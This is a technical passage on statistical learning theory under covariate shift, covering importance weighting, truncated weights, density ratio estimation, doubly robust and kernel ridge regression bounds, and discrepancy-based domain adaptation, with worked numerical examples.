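Weights can also improve the variance condition. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) studies weights ω(x) chosen so that the variance of the weighted excess loss is at most its mean. In classification, for example, disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x raises the expected loss there by |2η(x) − 1|, and using this increase as the weight gives a variance constant of 1 even where labels are noisy. Such weights are not density ratios, and they change the risk that the learner minimizes.

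### Effective sample size

Rejection sampling gives an intuition for the effective sample size of n/W, which is 10,000 in the running example. It keeps each training example with probability w/W. The retained examples are exact draws from Q, and there are about n/W of them, so ordinary ERM on them has a localized bound of Wd/n. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, call this method wasteful because it uses W training examples on average for each one it keeps.

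Weighting uses every example and can do better. In the example with constant predictions, the variance of the weighted estimate is E_P[w²] times what it would be with n examples from Q. Since E_P[w²] = 1 + χ² = 5.3, the 100,000 training examples give the same variance as about 19,000 test examples. In general, E_P[w²] is at most W. However, an effective sample size of n/(1 + χ²) is not guaranteed for every class, because hypotheses may differ most where w is largest.

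If the class is well-specified, weighting can increase the excess risk. Suppose the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere and the shift affects only an attribute that is independent of the features and irrelevant to the label. Ordinary least squares has an excess risk of about σ²d/n, as it would without shift. Weighted least squares has an excess risk of about (1 + χ²)σ²d/n, because it gives the examples unequal weights for no benefit.

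In the earlier example of Gaussian inputs whose mean shifts by a vector of length 3, 1 + χ² is about 8,100, so weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100,000 to about 12. Unweighted least squares has only 1.9 times its usual error in this example. Unweighted maximum likelihood has the same advantage over weighting for other well-specified models, as do some unweighted kernel estimators.

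### Unbounded density ratios

Requiring w to be bounded excludes some very mild shifts. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two Gaussians with the same variance whose means differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The density ratio is unbounded, but it exceeds 2 only at points more than 13.9 standard deviations from the training mean, and E_P[w²] is 1.0025.

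Cortes and colleagues therefore replace W with moments of w. For a ≥ 1, let

M_a = (E_Q[wᵃ])^(1/a).

This is the exponential of a *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how far Q is from P. M₁ equals E_P[w²], and M_a approaches W as a grows. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

E_P[w²ℓ(h, z)²] ≤ M_a R_Q(h)^(1 − 1/a).

If only E_P[w²] is finite, then a = 1 and the bound does not shrink with the risk. In that case their main theorem bounds the gap between the test risk and the weighted empirical risk, for every hypothesis at once, by

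2^(5/4) √(E_P[w²]) · ((p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ))/n)^(3/8).

Here p is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions. With p = 10, E_P[w²] = 10, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.59. The exponent is unusual because the proof first obtains a rate of 1/√n with a logarithmic factor, then replaces that factor with a small power of n to simplify the formula.

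This analysis is global. Cortes and colleagues also prove that, for bounded weights, if some hypothesis has a loss of 1 on every example, the largest gap is at least √(χ²/(4n)) with at least a fixed positive probability. The weighted empirical risk of that hypothesis is the average weight, which fluctuates around 1. Most of this fluctuation cancels when weighted ERM compares two hypotheses with nearly equal losses, so the lower bound does not rule out a fast rate for the excess risk.

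The same use of Hölder's inequality shows how much of the fast rate survives. For bounded excess losses that satisfy the variance condition under Q, a finite M_a gives

E_P[w²g_h²] ≤ C (R_Q(h) − R_Q(h_Q))^(1 − 1/a).

This is the power version of the variance condition with β = 1 − 1/a, which gives a rate of n^(−a/(a+1)). A finite second moment (a = 1) gives 1/√n, a = 2 gives n^(−2/3), and the rate approaches 1/n as a grows. Talagrand's inequality does not cover unbounded products w·g_h, but truncating the weights makes it applicable.

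### Truncated and flattened weights

*Truncation* replaces w with min(w, τ) for some threshold τ. The localized argument then applies with τ in place of W, except that inputs with w > τ now count too little. Excess losses in the running example are at most 4 in size, so this changes the mean weighted excess loss of any hypothesis by at most 4·Pr_Q(w > τ). Ignoring constants, the test excess risk is at most

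τd/n + Pr_Q(w > τ).

This version has the same trade-off as the earlier conversion for unweighted ERM, and the same rate of (d/n)^(a/(1+a)) when Pr_Q(w > τ) falls like τ⁻ᵃ, but it also covers misspecified convex classes. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the rate is 0.01 for a = 1, 0.002 for a = 2 and 0.001 for a = 3. For the two Gaussians 0.05 apart, the second term is negligible at a threshold of 2, so the bound is about 0.0002.

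Experiments by Cortes and colleagues show the danger of unbounded weights and the limits of truncating them. Their test inputs come from Gaussian clusters centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and their training inputs from clusters at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle are positive, and the hypotheses are lines tangent to the circle. When the training clusters had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the test clusters, the error of weighted ERM was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples. At 0.75 times, the error converged fairly quickly. The second moment of w is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test standard deviation.

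In the easier case, capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1%, and then it increased the error. Cortes and colleagues expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation error. Sorting the weights into quantiles and replacing each weight with the average in its quantile worked better. They chose the number of quantiles by cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with the original weights.

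Dividing the weights by their sum is also common. This changes the estimate of the risk, but not the hypothesis that ERM selects, because it divides every hypothesis's weighted loss by the same number.

*A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Zhang, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) describes two smoother alternatives. *Flattened* weights are wᵞ for some γ between 0 and 1. *Relative* weights are w/(αw + 1 − α), which never exceed 1/α. Both reduce variance but can bring back the bias that weighting was meant to remove. In the example with constant predictions, γ = 1/2 gives a prediction of about 0.19 and an excess risk of 0.10, half that of unweighted ERM.

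*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) derives flattened weights from a worst-case problem over all distributions close both to P and to a reference distribution, which combines the test inputs with the training labelling rule. When both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the weights are wᵞ. The paper's risk bound has separate terms for a change in the labelling rule, the bias from flattening, the effective sample size and the error in estimating w. Under conditions given in the paper, some intermediate γ has a smaller bound than either no weighting or full weighting. These finite-sample results require a bounded density ratio. Unlabelled test inputs are not enough to confirm that the true test distribution is as close to the reference as the method assumes.

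### Estimating the density ratio

In practice the learner must estimate w, usually from the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled test inputs. One method trains a classifier to distinguish the two samples. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives probability p that an input came from the test sample, the estimated ratio at that input is p/(1 − p). Another method, *least-squares importance fitting*, fits a function ŵ to minimize E_P[(ŵ − w)²]. The learner can do this without knowing w, because the expression equals E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_Q[ŵ] plus a constant, and sample averages estimate both expectations.

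To see how an error in ŵ affects the bound, let e² = E_Q[(ŵ/w − 1)²] be its mean squared relative error, and suppose that ŵ is zero wherever w is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error changes the mean weighted excess loss of h by at most

|E_P[(ŵ − w)g_h]| = |E_Q[(ŵ/w − 1)g_h]| ≤ e√(E_Q[g_h²]).

A global analysis bounds E_Q[g_h²] by a constant, so the ratio error adds a term of order e to the excess risk bound. The localized analysis bounds E_Q[g_h²] by Bε, where ε is the excess risk of h. If ŵ is bounded by a constant multiple of W, solving ε ≤ Wd/n + e√(Bε) for ε gives a bound of order Wd/n + Be². Ignoring constants, a 10% error in the ratio adds 0.1 to the global bound and 0.01 to the localized one. To keep the added term below 0.001, the ratio error must be below 0.1% for the global bound and below about 3% for the localized one.

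In well-specified regression with squared loss, an error in the estimated density ratio ŵ introduces no bias, because f* gives the best prediction at every input, whatever positive weight that input receives. If ŵ is at least half the true ratio w everywhere, the test excess risk is at most twice the excess risk weighted by ŵ.

Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating w as a separate first step. For a loss with upper bound M, they prove that any weight function u satisfies

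½R_Q(h)² ≤ (E_P[u ℓ(h, z)])² + M²E_P[(u − w)²].

Their algorithm minimizes an empirical version of the right-hand side over h and u together, so it can accept a less accurate ratio if that makes the weighted loss smaller. In their experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, it performed better than existing two-step methods. However, their theory uses global Rademacher complexity, and taking square roots in the inequality shows that the ratio error enters at first order.

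Yu, Zhou and Liu (2026) prove in *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the ratio error enters the excess risk only at fourth order if the true risk has what they call the derivative vanishing property. A fourth power is natural when the ratio error has no first-order effect on the best hypothesis, because an error of size e then moves that hypothesis by about e², and the excess risk grows with the square of that movement. For e = 0.1, e⁴ is 0.0001, while a first-order effect would give e² = 0.01.

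The density ratio is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a lower-dimensional representation of the inputs from labelled training data, then estimate the ratio between the distributions of the represented inputs. If the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, this ratio is enough for weighting the examples. Their bound includes an estimation error term of order m^(−β/(2β+k)), where m is the number of inputs used to estimate the ratio, k is their dimension, and β measures the smoothness of the logarithm of the ratio. For β = 2 and m = 100,000, the term is about 0.80 with 100 original dimensions and 0.08 with a five-dimensional representation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

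These rates are never faster than 1/√m, and the proof takes a supremum over the whole class. For fixed finite-dimensional classes, Jiao, Kang and colleagues separately show that the expected excess risk is of order 1/n. They also give a condition under which the leading constant in this risk is smaller with the representation than with the original inputs. Across six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

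### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines an estimated ratio ŵ with a preliminary regression estimate f̂₀, called a *pilot*. Lee and Ma, in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse an estimator that minimizes the sum of two averages. The first is over the n labelled training examples:

(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) [(yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² − (f̂₀(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))²].

The second is the average of (f̂₀(x) − h(x))² over m unlabelled test inputs. It uses the pilot's predictions in place of the missing test labels, and the first average corrects for errors in those predictions.

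If ŵ is exact, the expected value of the sum is the test risk, whatever the pilot. If the pilot is exact, the expected value is the test risk plus a constant that does not depend on h, whatever ŵ is. When neither is exact, the bias in comparing h with h_Q is

−2E_P[(ŵ − w)(f* − f̂₀)(h − h_Q)].

For predictions between −1 and 1, |h − h_Q| is at most 2, so the bias is at most four times the product of the two root-mean-square errors under P. If both errors are 0.1, the bias is at most 0.04. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), this bound shrinks like 1/√n.

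The general theorem of Lee and Ma bounds the test excess risk by the sum of this product, the global Rademacher complexities of the class under P and Q, and terms of order 1/√n and 1/√m. It holds when the class contains f*, labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and both preliminary estimates are bounded. The bound is not localized, and its constants are large. With ŵ ≤ 10, |f̂₀| ≤ 1 and 95% confidence, one of the 1/√n terms alone is about 1.2 at n = 100,000, which is more than the excess risk of always predicting zero (at most 1).

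Localization would also reduce the bias term. Near h_Q the factor h − h_Q is small, and the argument used for estimated weights turns the bias into a term of order

E_Q[(ŵ/w − 1)²(f̂₀ − f*)²].

If the two errors are unrelated and both are 0.1, this is 0.0001. The calculation works for any bounded convex class, including misspecified ones. Double robustness is most useful when the class is misspecified, because in a well-specified class an error in ŵ introduces no bias even without a pilot.

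For smooth models with d parameters that contain f*, Lee and Ma state a second theorem with a rate of 1/n. Apart from constants and a logarithm, its bound is

tr(I_P I_Q⁻¹)/n + d/m,

where I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices. They say that the rate holds for any bounded preliminary estimates, however inaccurate. This cannot be true without a further condition. Suppose there is no shift, so w = 1, and take ŵ = 1/2 and f̂₀ = 0. For a linear class, the expected objective is then E[h²] − E[f*h] plus a constant, and its minimizer is f*/2 instead of f*. By the localized calculation above, a rate of 1/n is plausible if both preliminary errors shrink like n^(−1/4).

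### One weight for each distribution

If the learner also has k labelled examples from Q, it can give one weight to the whole training sample and another to the whole test sample. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse this method for support vector machines, allowing both the inputs and the labelling rule to change. With total weight α on the test sample, the machine learns from the mixture αQ + (1 − α)P. Its effective sample size is

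min(k/α, n/(1 − α)).

When k = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the effective size is 2,000 if the two samples have equal total weight. It rises to 101,000 if every example has the same weight, but the mixture is then almost entirely P.

The analysis of learning the mixture is localized. It uses Klein and Rio's inequality and a power version of the variance condition, so the bound can improve as the classifier approaches the best one for the mixture. A separate theorem gives the largest test excess risk compatible with a given excess risk under the mixture.

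That conversion depends on how strongly each distribution favours one label at each input. Chen and Feng measure this by the density of positive examples minus the density of negative ones. If the difference is 0.2 under Q and −0.3 under P, the mixture favours the wrong label once P has more than 40% of the weight. Even when the favoured label stays the same, the difference under the mixture may be a tenth of that under Q. A mistake at that input then raises the error on test data by ten times as much as it raises the error under the mixture.

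For a class of problems in which the training and test boundaries may be tilted relative to each other, Chen and Feng prove that the best possible classification excess risk is of order

1/(k + ns²/(1 + nτ²)).

Here s is the strength of the training signal in the test direction and τ limits the tilt. With s = 1 and no tilt, each training example is about as useful as a test example. With τ = 0.1, 100,000 training examples are about as useful as 100 test examples. Collecting more adds almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty is about how P relates to Q. A procedure that checks its choices on test data achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor without knowing s or τ.

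Weighting also cannot correct systematically reversed training labels, however well the weights are chosen, because a non-negative weight cannot flip a label. A method that flips the labels would give an accurate classifier. Chen and Feng construct a class of such problems in which, when k ≤ n/2, the worst-case excess risk of every weighted Gaussian-kernel machine is exponentially larger than that of the best unrestricted method.

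## Kernel regression with shifted inputs

The linear model in the running example has ten features however much data there is. Kernel regression uses much larger classes, and the number of components that the data can determine grows with n. For these classes, the known lower bounds under covariate shift match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors, so no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

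### Kernels and their eigenvalues

A *kernel* K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − x′‖²). Each kernel defines a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which contains all weighted sums of the functions K(·, x) for different inputs x, and the limits of such sums. Every function in the space has a norm ‖f‖_K, which is typically large for functions that vary sharply. *Kernel ridge regression* selects the function f that minimizes

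(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + μ‖f‖_K²,

where μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the minimizer is always a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, xᵢ), so finding it only requires solving n linear equations.

Under mild conditions the kernel has an expansion

K(x, x′) = Σ λ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′).

The *eigenvalues* λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are non-negative. The *eigenfunctions* φ_j have mean square 1 under the input distribution, and the average product of any two different ones is zero. A function f = Σ θ_jφ_j then has mean square Σ θ_j² and squared norm Σ θ_j²/λ_j, so components with small eigenvalues add a lot to the norm. For many spaces of smooth functions, λ_j is of order j^(−2α), and a larger α means smoother functions. Linear regression on D features has only D nonzero eigenvalues, and this number is called its *rank*.

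These eigenvalues determine the local complexity. Suppose first that there is no shift, and consider the functions with norm at most 1 and mean square at most r. Together the two limits imply that Σ θ_j²/min(r, λ_j) ≤ 2. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for linear predictors then bounds the local complexity by

√((2/n) Σ min(r, λ_j)),

a form that goes back to work by Mendelson in 2002. Let N(r) be the number of eigenvalues above r. Each of these contributes r to the sum. For the usual kernels, the remaining eigenvalues add at most a constant multiple of r·N(r), and Ma and colleagues, whose results follow, call such eigenvalues *regular*. Ignoring constants, the fixed point therefore satisfies r* = N(r*)/n. This is the linear rate d/n with N(r*) in place of d.

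If λ_j = j^(−2α), then N(r) is about r^(−1/(2α)), which gives

r* = n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

For α = 1 and n = 100,000, r* is 0.0005 and about 46 eigenvalues exceed it. The global bound is of order 1/√n, or 0.003. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, N(r) grows only like log(1/r), and r* is about (log n)/n, or 0.0001.

### Unweighted ridge regression under a bounded shift

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the space contains the true function f* and that the noise has light tails and variance of order σ². They compute the eigenvalues under Q, because Q determines the test error. If w ≤ W and the penalty μ is at least a constant times 1/n, then with high probability the test excess risk of ordinary, unweighted ridge regression is at most

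4μW‖f*‖_K² + 80σ²W (log n/n) Σ λ_j/(λ_j + μW).

The first term is the squared bias from the penalty. The second is the variance, and its sum is roughly N(μW), the number of components the penalty does not suppress. Unweighted regression works here because w ≤ W implies E_P[f²] ≥ E_Q[f²]/W for every f, so any component that matters under Q is detectable in the training data, though perhaps only weakly.

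Let r = μW and ‖f*‖_K = 1. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is r + σ²W·N(r)/n. For λ_j = j^(−2α), its smallest value is of order

(σ²W/n)^(2α/(2α+1)).

With α = 1, σ = 1, W = 10 and n = 100,000, the error is 0.0001^(2/3), or about 0.0022, compared with 0.0005 without shift. The effective sample size is again n/W = 10,000, enough to estimate about 22 components instead of 46. The error grows by a factor of 4.6 rather than 10 because the estimator can offset some of the extra variance by accepting more bias.

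These numbers give only the order of the bound. With its constants and logarithm, the best guarantee the theorem gives is an excess risk of about 0.8, and always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 1.

The best penalty is r/W, which is 0.00022 in this example and 0.00046 without shift. If the learner kept the no-shift penalty, the bias term would be of order 0.0046. The learner needs only an upper bound on the density ratio to choose the penalty. For a kernel of rank D, the learner doesn't need this bound, because Ma and colleagues use the penalty μ = σ²D log n/n for any W. The error is then of order σ²WD/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

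### The matching lower bound

Ma and colleagues show that no method can do better in general by constructing a shift in which most training examples carry no information. Under Q, an input is an infinite sequence of random signs, and φ_j(x) is its jth entry. Under P, the input is drawn from Q with probability 1/W and is zero otherwise. Every function in the space equals zero at the zero input, so labels there contain only noise. The learner therefore has about n/W useful examples.

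The proof then uses *Fano's method* with a large set of functions that are well separated under Q but produce such similar training data that no procedure can reliably tell which one is true. For regular eigenvalues, the worst-case expected error of any estimator is at least a constant times the smallest value of r + σ²W·N(r)/n. This matches the upper bound except for the factor log n.

The result concerns the hardest shift for a given W, and other shifts with the same W can be much easier. In the earlier linear example with a trace of 19, the error only roughly doubled. Ma and colleagues leave bounds for a fixed pair of distributions to future work. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves upper bounds for individual pairs, but it covers smooth functions and uses nearest-neighbour averages instead of kernels. Its estimator sets the number of neighbours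 separately at each input, using an estimate of the training density there.

### Why a norm constraint can fail

Instead of adding a penalty, one could run ERM over all functions with norm at most 1. Without shift, this constrained estimator also achieves the optimal rate. Projecting an estimate onto a convex set that contains f* can only bring it closer to f*. Under shift, however, ERM projects using distances under P, which can move the estimate farther from f* under Q.

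Ma and colleagues show that this can happen even when the density ratio is bounded. Their example has λ_j = j^(−2) and f*(x) = x₁, whose norm is 1. Test inputs consist of n random signs. Training inputs are drawn the same way, except that the first entry is zero with probability 1 − 1/W.

Suppose W = 2,000, n = 100,000 and σ = 1. Lowering the first coefficient from 1 to 0.5 increases the training risk by only 0.25/2,000, or about 0.0001, and leaves three quarters of the allowed squared norm for the other coefficients. Fitting noise with those coefficients lowers the empirical risk by about 0.001. Constrained ERM therefore selects the smaller first coefficient, even though this adds 0.25 to the test risk. The rate for ridge regression is about 0.07, because its weaker penalty allows it to fit some noise without greatly shrinking the first coefficient. In simulations of these problems with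 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the squared norm of the ridge estimate grew like a power of W, although f* always had norm 1.

The general theorem gives a lower bound of order W³/n² on the worst-case error of constrained ERM, for W between about (log n)² and n^(2/3). This bound exceeds the ridge rate only when W is above about n^(4/7), which is about 720 when n = 100,000. In the running example, where W = 10, the bound is 0.0000001, so the theorem does not show that the constraint is harmful. Multiplying the localized bound under P by W gives an upper bound of order W·n^(−2/3) for constrained ERM in this construction. When W reaches n^(2/3), both bounds are of order 1, so this conversion cannot be improved there.

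Weighting would also solve the problem. In the weighted training risk, halving the first coefficient costs the full 0.25 on average.

### Truncated weights for unbounded ratios

The density ratio can be unbounded even for a mild shift, such as the earlier one between two Gaussians 0.05 apart. The bound E_P[w²] ≤ V² does not guarantee E_P[f²] ≥ E_Q[f²]/V², so the argument for unweighted ridge regression no longer applies.

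Ma and colleagues instead weight each squared error by min(w, τ) with τ = √(nV²), and keep the ridge penalty. They assume that |φ_j(x)| ≤ 1 for every j and x, and for simplicity state the result for fairly large noise. Up to constants, the excess risk is then at most the r that solves

r = √((σ²V² log³n/n) Σ min(r, λ_j)).

This is the fixed-point equation for the local complexity, with additional noise, shift and logarithmic factors. The proof is localized, applying Talagrand's inequality to functions close to f* under Q. For λ_j = j^(−2α), the rate is (σ²V² log³n/n)^(2α/(2α+1)). At n = 100,000 and V² = 10, this is again 0.0022 without the logarithms, but the log³n factor multiplies it by about 130. Since a ratio bounded by W also satisfies E_P[w²] ≤ W, the earlier lower bound also applies, and the method is optimal up to logarithms.

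The truncation error is small here because the eigenfunctions are bounded. With V² = 10, the threshold τ is 1,000, and up to 1% of test inputs may have a density ratio above it. In the general analysis of truncated weights, hypotheses could differ by a large amount on those inputs, so the truncation error was of order 0.01 or more. With bounded eigenfunctions, a function close to f* on average is also close at every input, with a squared difference at most of order Σ min(r, λ_j). For λ_j = j^(−2) and r = 0.0022, this sum is about 0.09, which reduces the truncation error to about 0.0009.

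When the inputs lie in a compact set and the eigenfunctions are continuous, each eigenfunction is bounded, but there may be no single constant that bounds them all. These assumptions therefore don't guarantee the condition, although Ma and colleagues say they do. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) cites an infinitely smooth kernel on [0, 1] whose eigenfunctions have no common bound.

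### Other loss functions

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends these results to convex losses that are Lipschitz on bounded intervals. Examples include the hinge loss used in support vector machines, the logistic loss, and the check loss used to estimate quantiles. Unlike ridge regression, these methods generally have no explicit solution, so the proofs rely on the local complexity. The variance condition now requires that, near f*, the excess risk is at least a constant times the mean squared distance from f*, under both P and Q.

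The table compares the resulting rates for n = 100,000, without constants or logarithms:

| Estimator | Assumption | Rank 10 | λ_j = j⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted ridge (Ma and colleagues) | w ≤ 10 | 0.001 | 0.0022 |
| Unweighted, general loss (Feng and colleagues) | w ≤ 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unweighted, general loss (Feng and colleagues) | E_P[w²] ≤ 10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Truncated weights (both papers) | E_P[w²] ≤ 10 | 0.001 | 0.0022 |

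Feng and colleagues describe their unweighted result for bounded ratios as optimal. It has the right dependence on n, but it contains W² where the lower bound has W.

They also conclude that the unweighted estimator is suboptimal when only the second moment is finite. However, they prove only an upper bound for it, and for finite rank their own assumptions give a better one. Let h = f̂ − f*, where f̂ is the estimate, and let the kernel have rank D. Since |φ_j| ≤ 1, h(x)² is at most D·E_Q[h²] at every input. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

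E_Q[h²] = E_P[wh²] ≤ √(V²·E_P[h⁴]) ≤ √(V²D·E_Q[h²]·E_P[h²]),

and therefore E_Q[h²] ≤ V²D·E_P[h²]. An unweighted estimator with training error of order D/n thus has test error of order V²D²/n, or 0.01 in place of 0.22. It keeps the fast rate in n, with an extra factor of D compared with truncated weights.

Feng and colleagues compare weighted and unweighted quantile regression with a Gaussian kernel in simulations, mostly with 500 labelled examples. With training inputs from N(0, 0.4) and test inputs from N(0.5, 0.3), where the second number is the variance, the two methods had similar errors. With N(0, 0.3) and N(1, 0.5), weighting gave a lower error at every penalty they tried. They attribute this to the density ratio being bounded in the first case and unbounded in the second. But the shift is also much larger in the second case. The ratio never exceeds about 4 in the first, while E_P[w²]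 is about 30,000 in the second, so a bound proportional to V²/n gives no useful guarantee there at n = 500.

They also trained support vector machines on four public datasets, using estimated weights. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the unweighted result first and the weighted result second. A larger C means a weaker penalty. The "best" column shows each method's highest accuracy over five values of C.

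| Dataset | C = 0.01 | Best C | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 26.0 / 74.0 | 63.7 / 74.9 | 62.5 / 64.3 |
| Dry bean | 26.6 / 82.4 | 74.8 / 82.4 | 66.8 / 69.6 |
| Magic04 | 62.1 / 62.1 | 77.9 / 80.4 | 74.4 / 74.8 |
| Banknote authentication | 23.7 / 81.1 | 94.0 / 98.6 | 91.9 / 91.9 |

Feng and colleagues found that, on three of the datasets, weighting helped most when the penalty was strong and made little difference when it was weak. This fits the theory for ridge regression, in which an unweighted estimator needs a weaker penalty under shift.

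### When the space does not contain the true function

All the rates so far assume that f* lies in the space. Gogolashvili and colleagues drop this assumption and study ridge regression with an arbitrary weight function v. Weighting by v makes the training data represent an input distribution P_v, whose density relative to P is v. As n grows, the estimator converges to the best approximation of f* under P_v. If this differs from the best approximation under Q, the difference is a bias that more data doesn't remove. The bias is zero if v = w, or for any v if the space contains f*. In the second case, constant weights are a reasonable choice.

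The theorem requires the space to contain a best approximation to the target function, which limits the kinds of misspecification it covers. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space can approximate any function with finite mean square arbitrarily well, so a function outside the space has no best approximation within it. The persistent bias therefore arises for smaller spaces, such as those of linear, polynomial or additive kernels, or kernels built from a fixed number of random features.

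In their simulations, Gogolashvili and colleagues drew training inputs from N(0, 0.5) and test inputs from N(1.5, 0.3), for which the density ratio peaks at about 360. The true function was exp(−1/x^(2k)), and the noise had standard deviation 0.05. They used a Gaussian kernel and the best penalty for each method. For k = 1, where the function is smooth, unweighted regression had a slightly lower error than weighted regression. For k = 25, where the function rises almost vertically from 0 to 1 near x = 1, weighting helped. The theorem does not predict a permanent bias in this case, so the gain reflects how well each method approximates the jump from a finite sample. In a separate test with polynomial kernels of degrees 1 to 7, repeated 100 times for each degree, weighting clearly helped for degree 1, where the model is a straight line.

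Gogolashvili and colleagues also give rates for weighted regression when the density ratio is unbounded but all its moments are finite and do not grow too fast. If α = 1 and f* is known only to lie in the space, the excess risk is of order n^(−2/3) when w is bounded, but their bound weakens to n^(−1/2) in the least favourable case they allow. Clipping the weights at a threshold that grows like a small power of n brings the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2/3). This result requires bounded labels but not a common bound on the eigenfunctions. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends the analysis from ridge regression to a family of methods that includes gradient descent with early stopping.

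### Estimating an unbounded ratio

The theory for truncated weights assumes that the learner knows w. Estimating an unbounded ratio with a kernel method is awkward because every function in the space of a bounded kernel is itself bounded. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid this by first estimating the bounded relative weights described earlier, u = w/(aw + 1 − a). They truncate the estimate and then recover the ordinary ratio from

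w = (1 − a)u/(1 − au).

Truncation is necessary because this formula magnifies errors in u when u is close to its upper limit, 1/a. For example, when a = 1/2, increasing u from 1.98 to 1.99 increases w from 99 to 199.

Liu and colleagues calculate how many unlabelled inputs from each distribution are enough for the estimated weights to work nearly as well as the true ones. If all moments of w are finite, this number is n^(1 + 1/(2b)), where b ≥ 1/2 measures the smoothness of u. For n = 100,000, this is ten billion at b = 1/2 and about 32 million at b = 1, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues do not prove that fewer would fail.

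Liu and colleagues' regression rates do not use the decay of the eigenvalues. If f* is known only to lie in the space, their excess risk is of order n^(−1/2), or 0.003, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. With a known ratio and λ_j = j^(−2), the localized rate is n^(−2/3). They suggest sharpening their result with finer measures of the kernel's capacity.

*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (August 2026) uses truncated weights to test whether a proposed regression function fits the test distribution. Its explicit error rates require a finite high-order moment of the density ratio and fast-decaying eigenvalues. It also assumes the ratio is known and leaves the effect of estimating it to future work.

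## Comparing the two distributions only on accurate hypotheses

The density ratio can be infinite, or very hard to estimate, even when a shift does little harm. A learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs can instead compare how often two hypotheses disagree under P and under Q. If every pair disagrees about equally often under both, a low training error implies a low test error, provided some hypothesis does well under both. Comparing only pairs in which both hypotheses have low training error can make the bound on test error much smaller.

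The argument needs a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared loss does not, so from here on R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are classification error rates, which do satisfy it. P(h ≠ h′) is the probability under P that h and h′ give different labels.

### The classical bound

The *ideal joint error* λ is the smallest total error that any one hypothesis achieves on the two distributions:

λ = min_{h∈H} (R_P(h) + R_Q(h)).

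The discrepancy is

disc_H = sup_{h,h′∈H} |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|.

Work by Ben-David, Blitzer and others in 2007 and 2008 showed that every h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc_H + λ.

To prove this, let h* be the hypothesis that attains λ. The test error of h is at most R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). Q(h ≠ h*) exceeds P(h ≠ h*) by at most disc_H, and P(h ≠ h*) is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). The two errors of h*, R_P(h*) and R_Q(h*), add up to λ.

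The discrepancy involves no labels, so the learner can estimate it from n training inputs and m test inputs. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended it to other losses and bounded the estimation error by the global Rademacher complexity on each sample, plus terms of order 1/√n and 1/√m. They also proved a variant that bounds the excess risk:

R_Q(h) − R_Q(h_Q) ≤ P(h ≠ h_P) + disc_H + P(h_P ≠ h_Q).

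The variant is better when labels are noisy. Suppose there is no shift and a random 10% of labels are wrong, so that h_P has an error of 0.1 and λ is 0.2. The classical bound on the error of h_P is then 0.3, whereas the variant correctly gives an excess risk of zero. When there is little label noise, P(ĥ ≠ h_P) shrinks at the fast rate by the localized bound from earlier. But disc_H does not shrink with more data, so under a real shift it soon dominates the bound.

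### Why the whole class overstates the shift

*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) uses thresholds on the real line to illustrate the problem. Let h_t predict 1 below t and 0 above it, and let the class contain every h_t and its opposite, 1 − h_t. The rule h_{1/2} is correct everywhere. One distribution is uniform on the wide interval [0, 1], and the other on the narrow interval [1/2 − ε, 1/2 + ε].

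The thresholds 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε disagree on every input in the narrow interval but on only a fraction 2ε of the wide one. The discrepancy is therefore 1 − 2ε, or 0.9 for ε = 0.05, which makes the classical bound nearly useless whichever interval is used for training. But each threshold is wrong on half of the narrow interval, so a learner trained on that interval would soon rule out both.

Zhang, Long and colleagues restrict the supremum to hypotheses with a training error of at most r:

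H_r = {h ∈ H : R_P(h) ≤ r},

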